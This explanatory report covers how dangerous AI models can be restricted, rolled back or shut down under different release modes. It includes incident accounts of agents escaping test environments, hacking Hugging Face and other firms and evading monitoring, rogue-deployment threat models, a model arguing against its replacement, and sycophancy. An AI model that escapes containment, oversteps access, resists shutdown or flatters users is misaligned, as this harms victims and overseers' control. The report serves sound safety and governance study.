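# Recalling or shutting down a dangerous AI model, by how it was released

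## Ways of releasing a model and what recall means for each

Recalling an AI model means withdrawing it after release so that its users can no longer run it. The difficulty depends mostly on where the copies are. A model is a large computer file, which can be stored on one company's servers or on thousands of private machines.

Suppose a language model passes its safety tests, but a month after its release researchers find that it will plan and carry out break-ins on company networks for anyone who words the request in a certain way. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can take the model offline the same afternoon. If a cloud company runs a copy for its own customers, the developer has to contact that company, whose engineers control the copy. If a bank runs a licensed copy on its own servers, perhaps without an internet connection, someone on site has to turn it off.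 If the developer has posted the model online for anyone to download, it can take down the page, but the copies people have already saved will keep working.

Developers should expect to learn of some dangers only after release. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons: testing before release misses some risks, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by connecting it to outside tools.

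### Weights, inference and other basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, which is called inference. Most people instead use an app or write software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which returns the model's answers without giving them the weights.

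The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Each step an agent takes needs inference, so the agent can do nothing further once inference is cut off. This does not erase passwords the agent has already copied, and ordinary programs it has started elsewhere may keep running.

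Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model however they like, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

### Who holds the weights, who can stop the model and who can watch it

A release mode is the way a developer makes a model available. The mode affects recall by determining who holds the weights, who can stop inference, and who can see what the model is doing.

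The developer controls the recall of a developer-served model, because it keeps the weights and offers only an app or an API. It can watch the traffic, limit how many requests a customer sends, and block a customer at any moment. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts these controls among the advantages of remote APIs.

A cloud-hosted model is one that customers reach through a cloud company's managed service. One example is Amazon Bedrock, on which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS owns and operates. Developers have no access to those accounts, or to the logs and customer prompts, according to AWS documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend a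 customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the terms or fails to respond to inquiries.

The contract determines who can see the traffic on Bedrock, and it can change within months. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Under the version in force by October, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. AWS retains nothing for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so there may be no record to search after an incident.

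Customer-held models run on hardware that the customer controls. Google offers its Gemini models this way through Google Distributed Cloud, which ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks and can be either connected to a network or air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. The customer has the machines and the power supply. It is less clear whether the customer effectively has the weights, because Google combines the product with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it and may prevent the machine's owner from copying the model out. Google cannot monitor an air-gapped model or switch it off remotely. Another company may also operate the hardware for the customer. The cloud company Cirrascale offers to run Gemini on such equipment in its own data centres, according to a press release carried by StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands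 Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. Each person with a copy can see what that copy does and stop it, but nobody can do this for every copy, and there is no list of everyone who has one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* identifies this as a problem for detection in particular, since people can use and modify an open model without anyone monitoring them.

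| Release mode | Who holds the weights | Who can stop inference | Who can see what the model is doing | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-served | The developer | The developer | The developer, within its privacy terms | Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own infrastructure |
| Cloud-hosted | The developer, and the cloud company for the copy it runs | The cloud company | The cloud company, as far as its terms allow; the developer only if the terms say so | Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock |
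| Customer-held | The developer, and the customer's machines, possibly in encrypted form | The customer; the supplier too, if it has a connection and the right to use it | The customer | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud |
| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Each holder, for its own copies | Each holder, for its own copies | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |

The cloud company that bills a customer for a model may not be the company that runs it. Microsoft sells Claude models through its Foundry service in two versions, one on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure and one on Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the service in both, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, and Claude Fable 5.2 comes only in the version on Anthropic's infrastructure. So for a recall, a Foundry customer who uses Fable 5.2 is much closer to the first row of the table than to the second. AWS customers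 also have two options, because AWS (2026) launched Claude Fable 5 on both Bedrock and a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS. Anyone planning a recall would need to know which version or service each customer was using.

### Mixed modes, and the gap between available and usable

The four modes simplify a spectrum. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat apps and APIs, to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download without restrictions. The most important step for recall is when the weights leave the developer's control. Publishing the training data as well helps researchers a good deal but hardly affects how recallable the model is.

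A model can also be released in several modes at once. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and AWS offers the same model on Bedrock. If AWS dropped it, Bedrock customers would lose access, but downloaded copies would still work. A recall that fully succeeds in one mode can therefore leave residual copies (ones that are still running or that someone could start) in another.

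A model can be available even if few people are able to use it. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release from practical access. By their figures, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips to run in a compressed form. At about $25,000 a chip, that is $200,000, not including servers. At its original precision, and with the longest inputs it accepts, the model needs twelve chips, or about $300,000. Few individuals will spend that much, but renting the hardware costs far less up front, and small models don't need it at all. The same paper notes that a reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights, can run on a personal computer.

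Most people use a model through whatever route is easiest. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk on the same work, Solaiman (2025) asked who in the audience had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one. Even after a dangerous model's weights are public, most casual users will probably lose access in practice if the popular hosting services drop it. A criminal group with money for chips will still have access, as will anyone for whom the small version is good enough.

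### Recall, shutdown, rollback and deprecation

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment correction" for any restriction that a developer places on a released model in response to danger. These restrictions range from blocking particular users to model shutdown, which covers both taking the model off the market and destroying it. In between are capping the number of requests, filtering or disabling certain abilities, and forbidding certain uses. They say that the scheme is for models whose developer, or another upstream party, still controls access, and that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

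A shutdown stops the copies of a model that are running, whether or not someone later starts them again. A recall takes away users' ability to run the model at all. For a developer-served model, one action can do both. For open weights, a shutdown doesn't recall the model. The police could in principle switch off every machine now running it, but anyone who still had the file on a disk could start it again. A developer can also recall a model without shutting it down, by withdrawing it from every customer but continuing to use it internally, which doesn't help if the danger is inside the company.

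A recall can be temporary. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026 and later became available again.

Rollback means replacing a version of a model with an earlier one, for example because an update introduced the danger. Whoever runs a model centrally can do this for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish and recommend a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that anyone will install it, and people who want the dangerous version have a reason to keep using it.

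Deprecation is the routine retirement of an old version on an announced date. It is deliberately slow, to give customers time to move their software, so it is unsuitable for an emergency. AWS launched Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock on September 1, 2026, and in *Claude Fable 5.1* it promises to keep the model available there until at least September 1, 2027, with a "legacy" period of at least six months. Anthropic's page for Foundry customers marks Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated but still offers both.

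### Misuse, rogue agents and rogue copies elsewhere

What defenders should do also depends on what has gone wrong, and the word "dangerous" covers at least three situations.

The most familiar problem is misuse, in which the model does what a person asks and the person means harm. Solaiman's example is the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on January 1, 2025, after using ChatGPT to work on the plan. Solaiman thinks the model's simple interface made it easy for a person without technical skill to use, but that the model itself was not the cause. When the developer or a cloud company runs the model, the natural response is to find and block the account, or to filter the kind of answer that helped. Withdrawing the model from millions of other people makes sense only if the ability being misused is very dangerous and the narrower measures keep failing. If the model runs on the attacker's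 own computer, there is no account to block.

A rogue AI, which poses a different problem, is an AI system that pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend and that resists or escapes their control. It may do so while running on the developer's own servers. The evaluation organisation METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected the second finding to weaken within months. Companies took part voluntarily and could drop out without public notice, so the assessment covers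 firms that were willing to be examined.

Something close to this later happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping test runs and quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible. That model was for internal research only, so there was no release to recall, and blocking customers would not have helped.

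In such a case, the developer needs to find the agents' processes and stop them faster than they can spread or hide. Owning the machines is a large advantage, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) cautions that powerful systems run across many computers and there is no single plug to pull. OpenAI's stated aim, according to Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

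The worst case for recall is a rogue model on hardware that nobody responsible controls. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls this a "rogue external deployment", as distinct from an internal one. The weights leave the data centre and the model runs on outside machines, where further fine-tuning can remove its safety training. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. Open weights make theft unnecessary, because a rogue model could start from an ordinary download. In either case the developer cannot switch the model off, and defenders have to work through whoever supplies the computers, the network connection or the electricity. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a plan for containing and neutralising an AI system that is already outside human control, and finds that very little existing work addresses this stage,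 compared with the extensive work on alignment and prevention.

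## Finding where a dangerous model is running and who can stop it

Stopping a dangerous model requires knowing which model is doing the damage, where it is running and who can switch it off. Finding this out can take longer than the shutdown. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it took nine days for anyone to connect the attack to OpenAI, whose models were responsible.

In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, set out four questions for anyone ordering an emergency shutdown. Their piece comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The questions are:

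1. Where is the incident coming from?
2. What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt it?
3. Who controls that means of stopping it, and how can others contact them?
4. How will anyone check that it worked?

They call the party with technical control the "intervention owner", which may not be the company that developed or owns the technology. For example, a cloud company can be the intervention owner for another firm's model, and an electricity supplier can be one for a data centre.

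### Tracing an incident to its source

An agent's model often runs in a data centre while a program on another machine sends it requests and acts on its answers. The victim's network records lead to that other machine, or to a relay in front of it, and investigators have to trace the model from there.

The company that rents out the machine will have a billing record with the customer's name or at least a means of payment. If the machine's outgoing traffic includes requests to a commercial API, the API's operator can look for an account that made matching requests at the same times. If there is no such traffic, the model is probably running on the machine itself or on another one that the same person controls, and AI companies may have no record of what happened.

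How far investigators get depends on the release mode:

| Release mode | Evidence of where the incident comes from | Narrowest action likely to work, and its owner | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-served | The developer's request logs and account records | Block one account (the developer) | The developer's logs show no more requests, and no new account takes up the same activity |
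| Cloud-hosted | The cloud company's billing and account records, and any prompts it keeps | Suspend one customer's access (the cloud company) | The cloud company's usage records |
| Customer-held | Network traces that lead to the customer, then the customer's own logs | Stop one process or server (the customer) | Someone inspects the machines, on site if they are air-gapped |
| Open weights | Network traces and hosting bills that lead to particular machines | Stop those machines (their owner or hosting company) | The owner or host can check those machines, but nobody can check for other copies |

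Some of these records may not exist. AWS does not keep prompts for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so bills could show which customers used such a model heavily but not what they used it for. An attacker can also pay for a server with a stolen card, in which case the bill may not identify them.

Model fingerprinting identifies a model from its behaviour, for instance by asking it chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. It has limited use in an emergency. An attacker has no reason to let their agents answer an investigator's questions, and fine-tuning can change how a model replies. Even a perfect match gives only the model's name. That helps if the model is closed, because the company behind it probably has logs and can stop inference, but it doesn't show which of the many people with a copy of an open-weight model is running it.

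### Choosing an action and checking it

Feldgoise and colleagues stress that the same kind of action can be narrow or broad. Cutting power to one chip affects very few people, but cutting it to a whole data centre could disrupt thousands of unrelated customers. They suggest measures such as filtering an internet address or restricting API access to stop a person who is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the parties that control them.

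A developer whose records show which account is behind an attack can block that account without cutting off innocent customers. If it knows only that one of its models is involved, it may have to choose between stopping the model for everyone and letting the attack continue while it searches for the account.

Confirming that a model has been shut down is difficult, because an attack may also stop when the agents move to another target. The best evidence comes from the machines that were running the model, which the victim usually can't access.

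### How Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in

The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's internal research prototype did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the commercial version, also took part.

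Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which OpenAI's August technical report dates to July 11–13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out important security alerts. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and reported the incident to the police.

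Hugging Face still did not know whose model had attacked it. Its staff analysed a log of more than 17,000 events with the help of an open-weight model. From the log they could tell that an autonomous system of agents was responsible and reconstruct what it had done. Hugging Face suggested that the model might be a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one without safeguards. In fact, a leading developer was running the models itself and had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

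OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch about the break-in at Hugging Face before either knew that OpenAI was connected to it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but at first saw no link with Hugging Face.

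On July 20, OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at an outside company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

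It took about a day to get from OpenAI's alert to the source of the attack, but the alert came six days after the break-in had ended. According to OpenAI's report, the agents triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's internal systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

The match relied on stolen credentials, a server name and a shared account, which are ordinary evidence in a computer crime investigation. It also relied on OpenAI having its own alert and being willing to call the victim. A criminal running an open-weight model would have had no reason to call. Investigators might still have found the server through its hosting company, but without help from the person running the model.

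### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

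On July 5, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet. Judged by CSET's questions, OpenAI had chosen a narrow action and restarted without establishing that it was enough. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

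This was partly a problem of ownership inside one company. OpenAI had full technical control of the models from the start, but a shutdown also needs someone who understands the evidence and has the authority to act on it. The company says it has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, someone who is unsure should stop the run, whereas in June the run continued.

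OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. No such monitor was running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but it describes how a later system performs on an incident the company had already studied closely.

### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI widened its shutdown over ten days. Its responders first stopped the ExploitGym runs that were in progress. Early on July 20, they ended six processes and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the models. Later that day, they blocked all ExploitGym runs and cut outgoing network access for every job in that research environment.

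By July 23, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family and locked down its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the prototype and models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which staff had only just found and which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

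That last checkpoint shows why CSET's fourth question matters. OpenAI owned the machines, treated the incident as an emergency and had outside specialists helping, but it still missed a copy for six days after staff reported the shutdown complete. A developer with copies at several cloud companies would presumably find it harder to account for them all.

OpenAI did not need to withdraw the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers lost nothing. But the company delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

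Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The alert, the identification and the shutdown all came later. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, and Hugging Face's disclosure supports the part of the account about Hugging Face's systems.

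### Outsiders who cannot stop a closed model

OpenAI had never released the prototype, so its weights were under tighter control than those of any commercial model. During the attack, however, Hugging Face could push the agents out of its own systems but could not stop the models, and it did not know whom to ask. The agents kept working after the break-in ended, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

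Several other companies each controlled a small part of the infrastructure used in the attack. OpenAI's first public statement (2026), as updated on July 28, lists four accounts on four outside services that the agents had got into. The agents used one as a relay and staging area and another for storage. They also launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Any of these companies could have closed one route if it had known about it, but none could have stopped inference.

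Closed weights made a great difference once OpenAI knew what was happening, because it had all the known copies and could stop the models everywhere. But an outsider benefits from this only after the developer has noticed the problem and decided to act. Until then, the outsider can defend only its own systems, much as it would against an open-weight model.

### The later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

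OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplies test environments, had left internet access open during the tests.

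Anthropic began its review on July 23, about three months after the earliest incidents in April. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. It notified the organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

The attacks had already ended by then, and Anthropic reports that it halted the tests rather than withdrawing a model. In one case, the internal research model had ended its own attack after concluding that the target was real. In another, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI could limit the damage without controlling the model or knowing that an AI model was involved.

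Anthropic could go back through months of runs because it had kept the transcripts. This is an advantage of models that a developer runs itself, but stored transcripts are a weak safeguard if nobody reads them until another company has an accident.

Organisations other than the developer sometimes test a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. In a case like this, the tester may be the first able to see the problem and end the run.

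Much less is known about Meta's case. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Mann's unnamed sources blamed a mistake in setting up the test environment and said Meta had been working with Irregular, the same partner as in Anthropic's incidents. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases and promised a full retrospective.

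An August letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), asked when and how the company first detected the activity and when it told the affected organisations. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or the victims noticed first, or how long the victims went without a warning. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23, would require developers to report some serious incidents, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it exempts those that happen during structured testing.

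## Restricting, rolling back or shutting down a model its developer serves

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through several points where the developer can intervene. The service typically checks the customer's account and counts the customer's recent requests. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and sends everything to one of many running copies. Filters may then inspect the answer. If the model acts as an agent, the service may control which tools it can use. The developer can change each of these separately, so it has many options short of switching the model off.

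### The range of deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort these options into five groups. They don't say how long each takes, so the times below are rough estimates that assume the developer has already built the controls.

| Correction | What the developer changes | Time to take effect | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Account permissions | Minutes, once the developer knows which account to block | A known attacker | Attackers with new or stolen accounts |
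| Limits on request rates | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or connected apps | Minutes | Harm that needs volume, such as mass phishing | A single dangerous answer |
| Limits on capabilities | Output filters, length of input, fine-tuning, autonomy, or the model's training | Minutes to hours for a setting or filter, weeks or more for retraining | One kind of dangerous output or behaviour | Disguised requests, and dangers nobody thought to filter |
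| Limits on uses | Terms of use, access to tools such as web browsing, or a narrower version of the model | Minutes for a tool; much longer for a rule that staff must enforce | Failures in high-stakes settings | Customers who hide what they are doing |
| Shutdown | Access for all customers, running processes, electrical power or the stored weights | Minutes to about a day | All further inference on the copies it reaches | Copies elsewhere, and harm already under way |

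A developer can limit users with a blocklist, which bans certain accounts, or an allowlist, which cuts off everyone who isn't on it. An allowlist makes sense when the attackers are numerous or unknown. Both require the developer to know who the users are, which is harder when people reach the model through another company's app. The developer may see only the app company's account, and blocking that account would cut off all the app's users.

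Rate limits are useful when the danger comes from scale. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, because they no longer stall a few minutes into each hour. Journalists discover that a political group is using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it identifies the attackers.

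Filters can catch specific material, such as computer code that looks like malware or the genome sequence of a virus. Retraining the model is slower and may not remove a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, only steers it away from dangerous outputs. Someone may later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the training. More crudely, the developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. That makes long agent tasks harder but also breaks any customer's software that sends longer inputs.

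Shutdown can mean several things. Taking a model off the market cuts off its customers. Cutting the power to part of a data centre stops every copy there. Decommissioning, which destroys the model's data or hardware, is the only form the developer can't reverse. The paper also lists a moratorium, under which the model stays off until an independent reviewer approves its return.

A developer can combine these measures. For example, it might let outside auditors keep fine-tuning the full model while giving ordinary customers a narrower version that they cannot fine-tune.

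### Preparing for an emergency and carrying out a correction

O'Brien and colleagues take their procedure from cybersecurity and divide it into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

In the preparation stage, the developer works out the ways its model could contribute to a catastrophe, then sets a threshold and an action for each one. For biological weapons, the threshold might be clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. If the developer found such evidence, staff would hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to an allowlist of safety-critical customers. Everyone else would get the previous generation of the model until the developer had fixed the problem.

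The plan also has to specify who may act. The paper offers Toyota's Andon cord, which let anyone on the production line pause production, as one way to share this authority. But people are sometimes too slow, whoever has the authority. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. The paper therefore suggests automatic corrections where the threat and the threshold are clear, and a manual trigger for dangers nobody foresaw.

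During monitoring and analysis, the developer keeps testing the released model, watches its inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, researchers and the press. Staff have to separate real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity such as security tests. If a trigger is too sensitive, either the developer will take the model down for no reason or staff will learn to ignore alerts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

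Thorough monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for watching its research models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it monitors.

The execution stage has two parts, which the paper calls containment and remediation. Containment limits the immediate damage. If a user is designing a pathogen, disabling the account may be enough, unless the design is already circulating. Remediation fixes the underlying fault, perhaps by retraining the model, and requires testing to check that the repair works and has not caused new problems. Meanwhile, the developer alerts government agencies and other AI companies whose models may have the same weakness, and helps safety-critical customers move to a backup.

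In the recovery stage, the developer decides whether to bring the model back. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe, with outside auditors involved in the testing. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing customers a minimum uptime could pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model early, unless the contracts include an exception for emergencies.

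Another of the paper's scenarios shows how much depends on the choice of trigger. A user asks a model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with questions about its own project. At first, about 15% of the model's answers are irrelevant to the customer's request. Only a tenth of those reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, because software handles the rest. If all of those people complained, complaints would come to 1.5% of all answers. The company's automatic limit is 3%. If the company counts complaints as a share of all answers, they reach the limit only once irrelevant answers have doubled to 30%, which takes roughly another hour in the scenario.

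The automatic limit then closes the API to all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded that a hack is under way, though it doesn't yet know that the model is responsible. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waking them, as the written plan allows.

### What developers have committed to

A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press argued that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. More companies have since published safety policies, bringing the total to twelve by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, and nine set conditions for halting deployment.

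Most of the conditions that METR quotes concern whether to release a model. Amazon promises ways to escalate reported incidents and fix them quickly, and Google DeepMind may revise its safeguards based on monitoring after release. Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it couldn't sufficiently reduce a risk. None of these passages sets a time limit for withdrawing a model from customers who already use it.

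Anthropic's 2025 policy, version 2.2, was more explicit. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or substituting a weaker model in one subject area. If those failed, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold. Anthropic released a substantially different version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, with sections on risk reports, a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. The 2025 wording is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do today.

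OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers to a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Incident reports can reach the company through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or journalists. Staff then judge how severe the incident is, and response teams investigate and contain it. The framework gives no deadline for restricting or withdrawing a model. The plan may contain one, but outsiders can't hold OpenAI to an unpublished deadline.

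OpenAI became more specific after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though mainly about its own research. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is a long time for a fast agent, but far less than the weeks that passed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or testing. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, which it had not yet released.

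The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their emergency capabilities. OpenAI said it could rapidly roll back models worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year, including on internal copies, and had run at least one live emergency drill. It also reported having a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the 12-hour figure can apply only to copies that Z.ai controls.

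The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives its signatories between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, to report a serious incident to the authorities. A model could do a great deal of harm before that deadline.

### Dated versions, rollback and retirement

Developers often sell several fixed versions of a model, known as snapshots, and put the release date in the name. A customer's software can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07" and keep getting that version, or use the shorter name "gpt-5". Snapshots make rollback easier because the developer has a known earlier version to return to. But replacing the newest snapshot may not affect customers whose software requests an older one, so if the older one is also dangerous, the developer has to withdraw it separately.

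A complete shutdown also has to include versions that customers have fine-tuned. In ordinary retirements, OpenAI gives these the same shutdown date as the base model. Versions are easy to overlook. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported the end of one version of GPT-4o, but two snapshots from 2024 remain available through the API until January 14, 2027.

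Developers normally give months of warning before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. On that schedule, a model withdrawn because it helped people build weapons would remain available to them for another 60 days.

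OpenAI can move faster when "safety or compliance concerns" require it. Anthropic's page lists no such exception to its 60-day notice period, but customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026, the same month the model launched. Advance notice protects customers from ordinary business decisions but may not apply in an emergency.

Advance notice of a shutdown could also be dangerous if the model itself is the problem. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other options, it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". These tests don't show that a model would act this way in real use, but a developer that suspected it had a rogue AI would have good reason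 not to announce the shutdown date where the model could read it.

A model still exists after its developer retires it. Requests for a retired model on the Claude API return a not-found error, but Anthropic still has the weights. In November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to all paying users of its app and to API customers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI likewise says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

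Keeping the weights lets investigators study the model to find out what went wrong, and lets the developer restore it if the alarm turns out to be false. But an employee could also restart the stored model, or a thief could steal it. Anthropic stated no exception to its promise for a model that it has withdrawn as dangerous. By contrast, the company had said in version 2.2 of its safety policy that it would delete a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately.

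### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model is OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company recognised that this could be a safety problem, for example for users with poor mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

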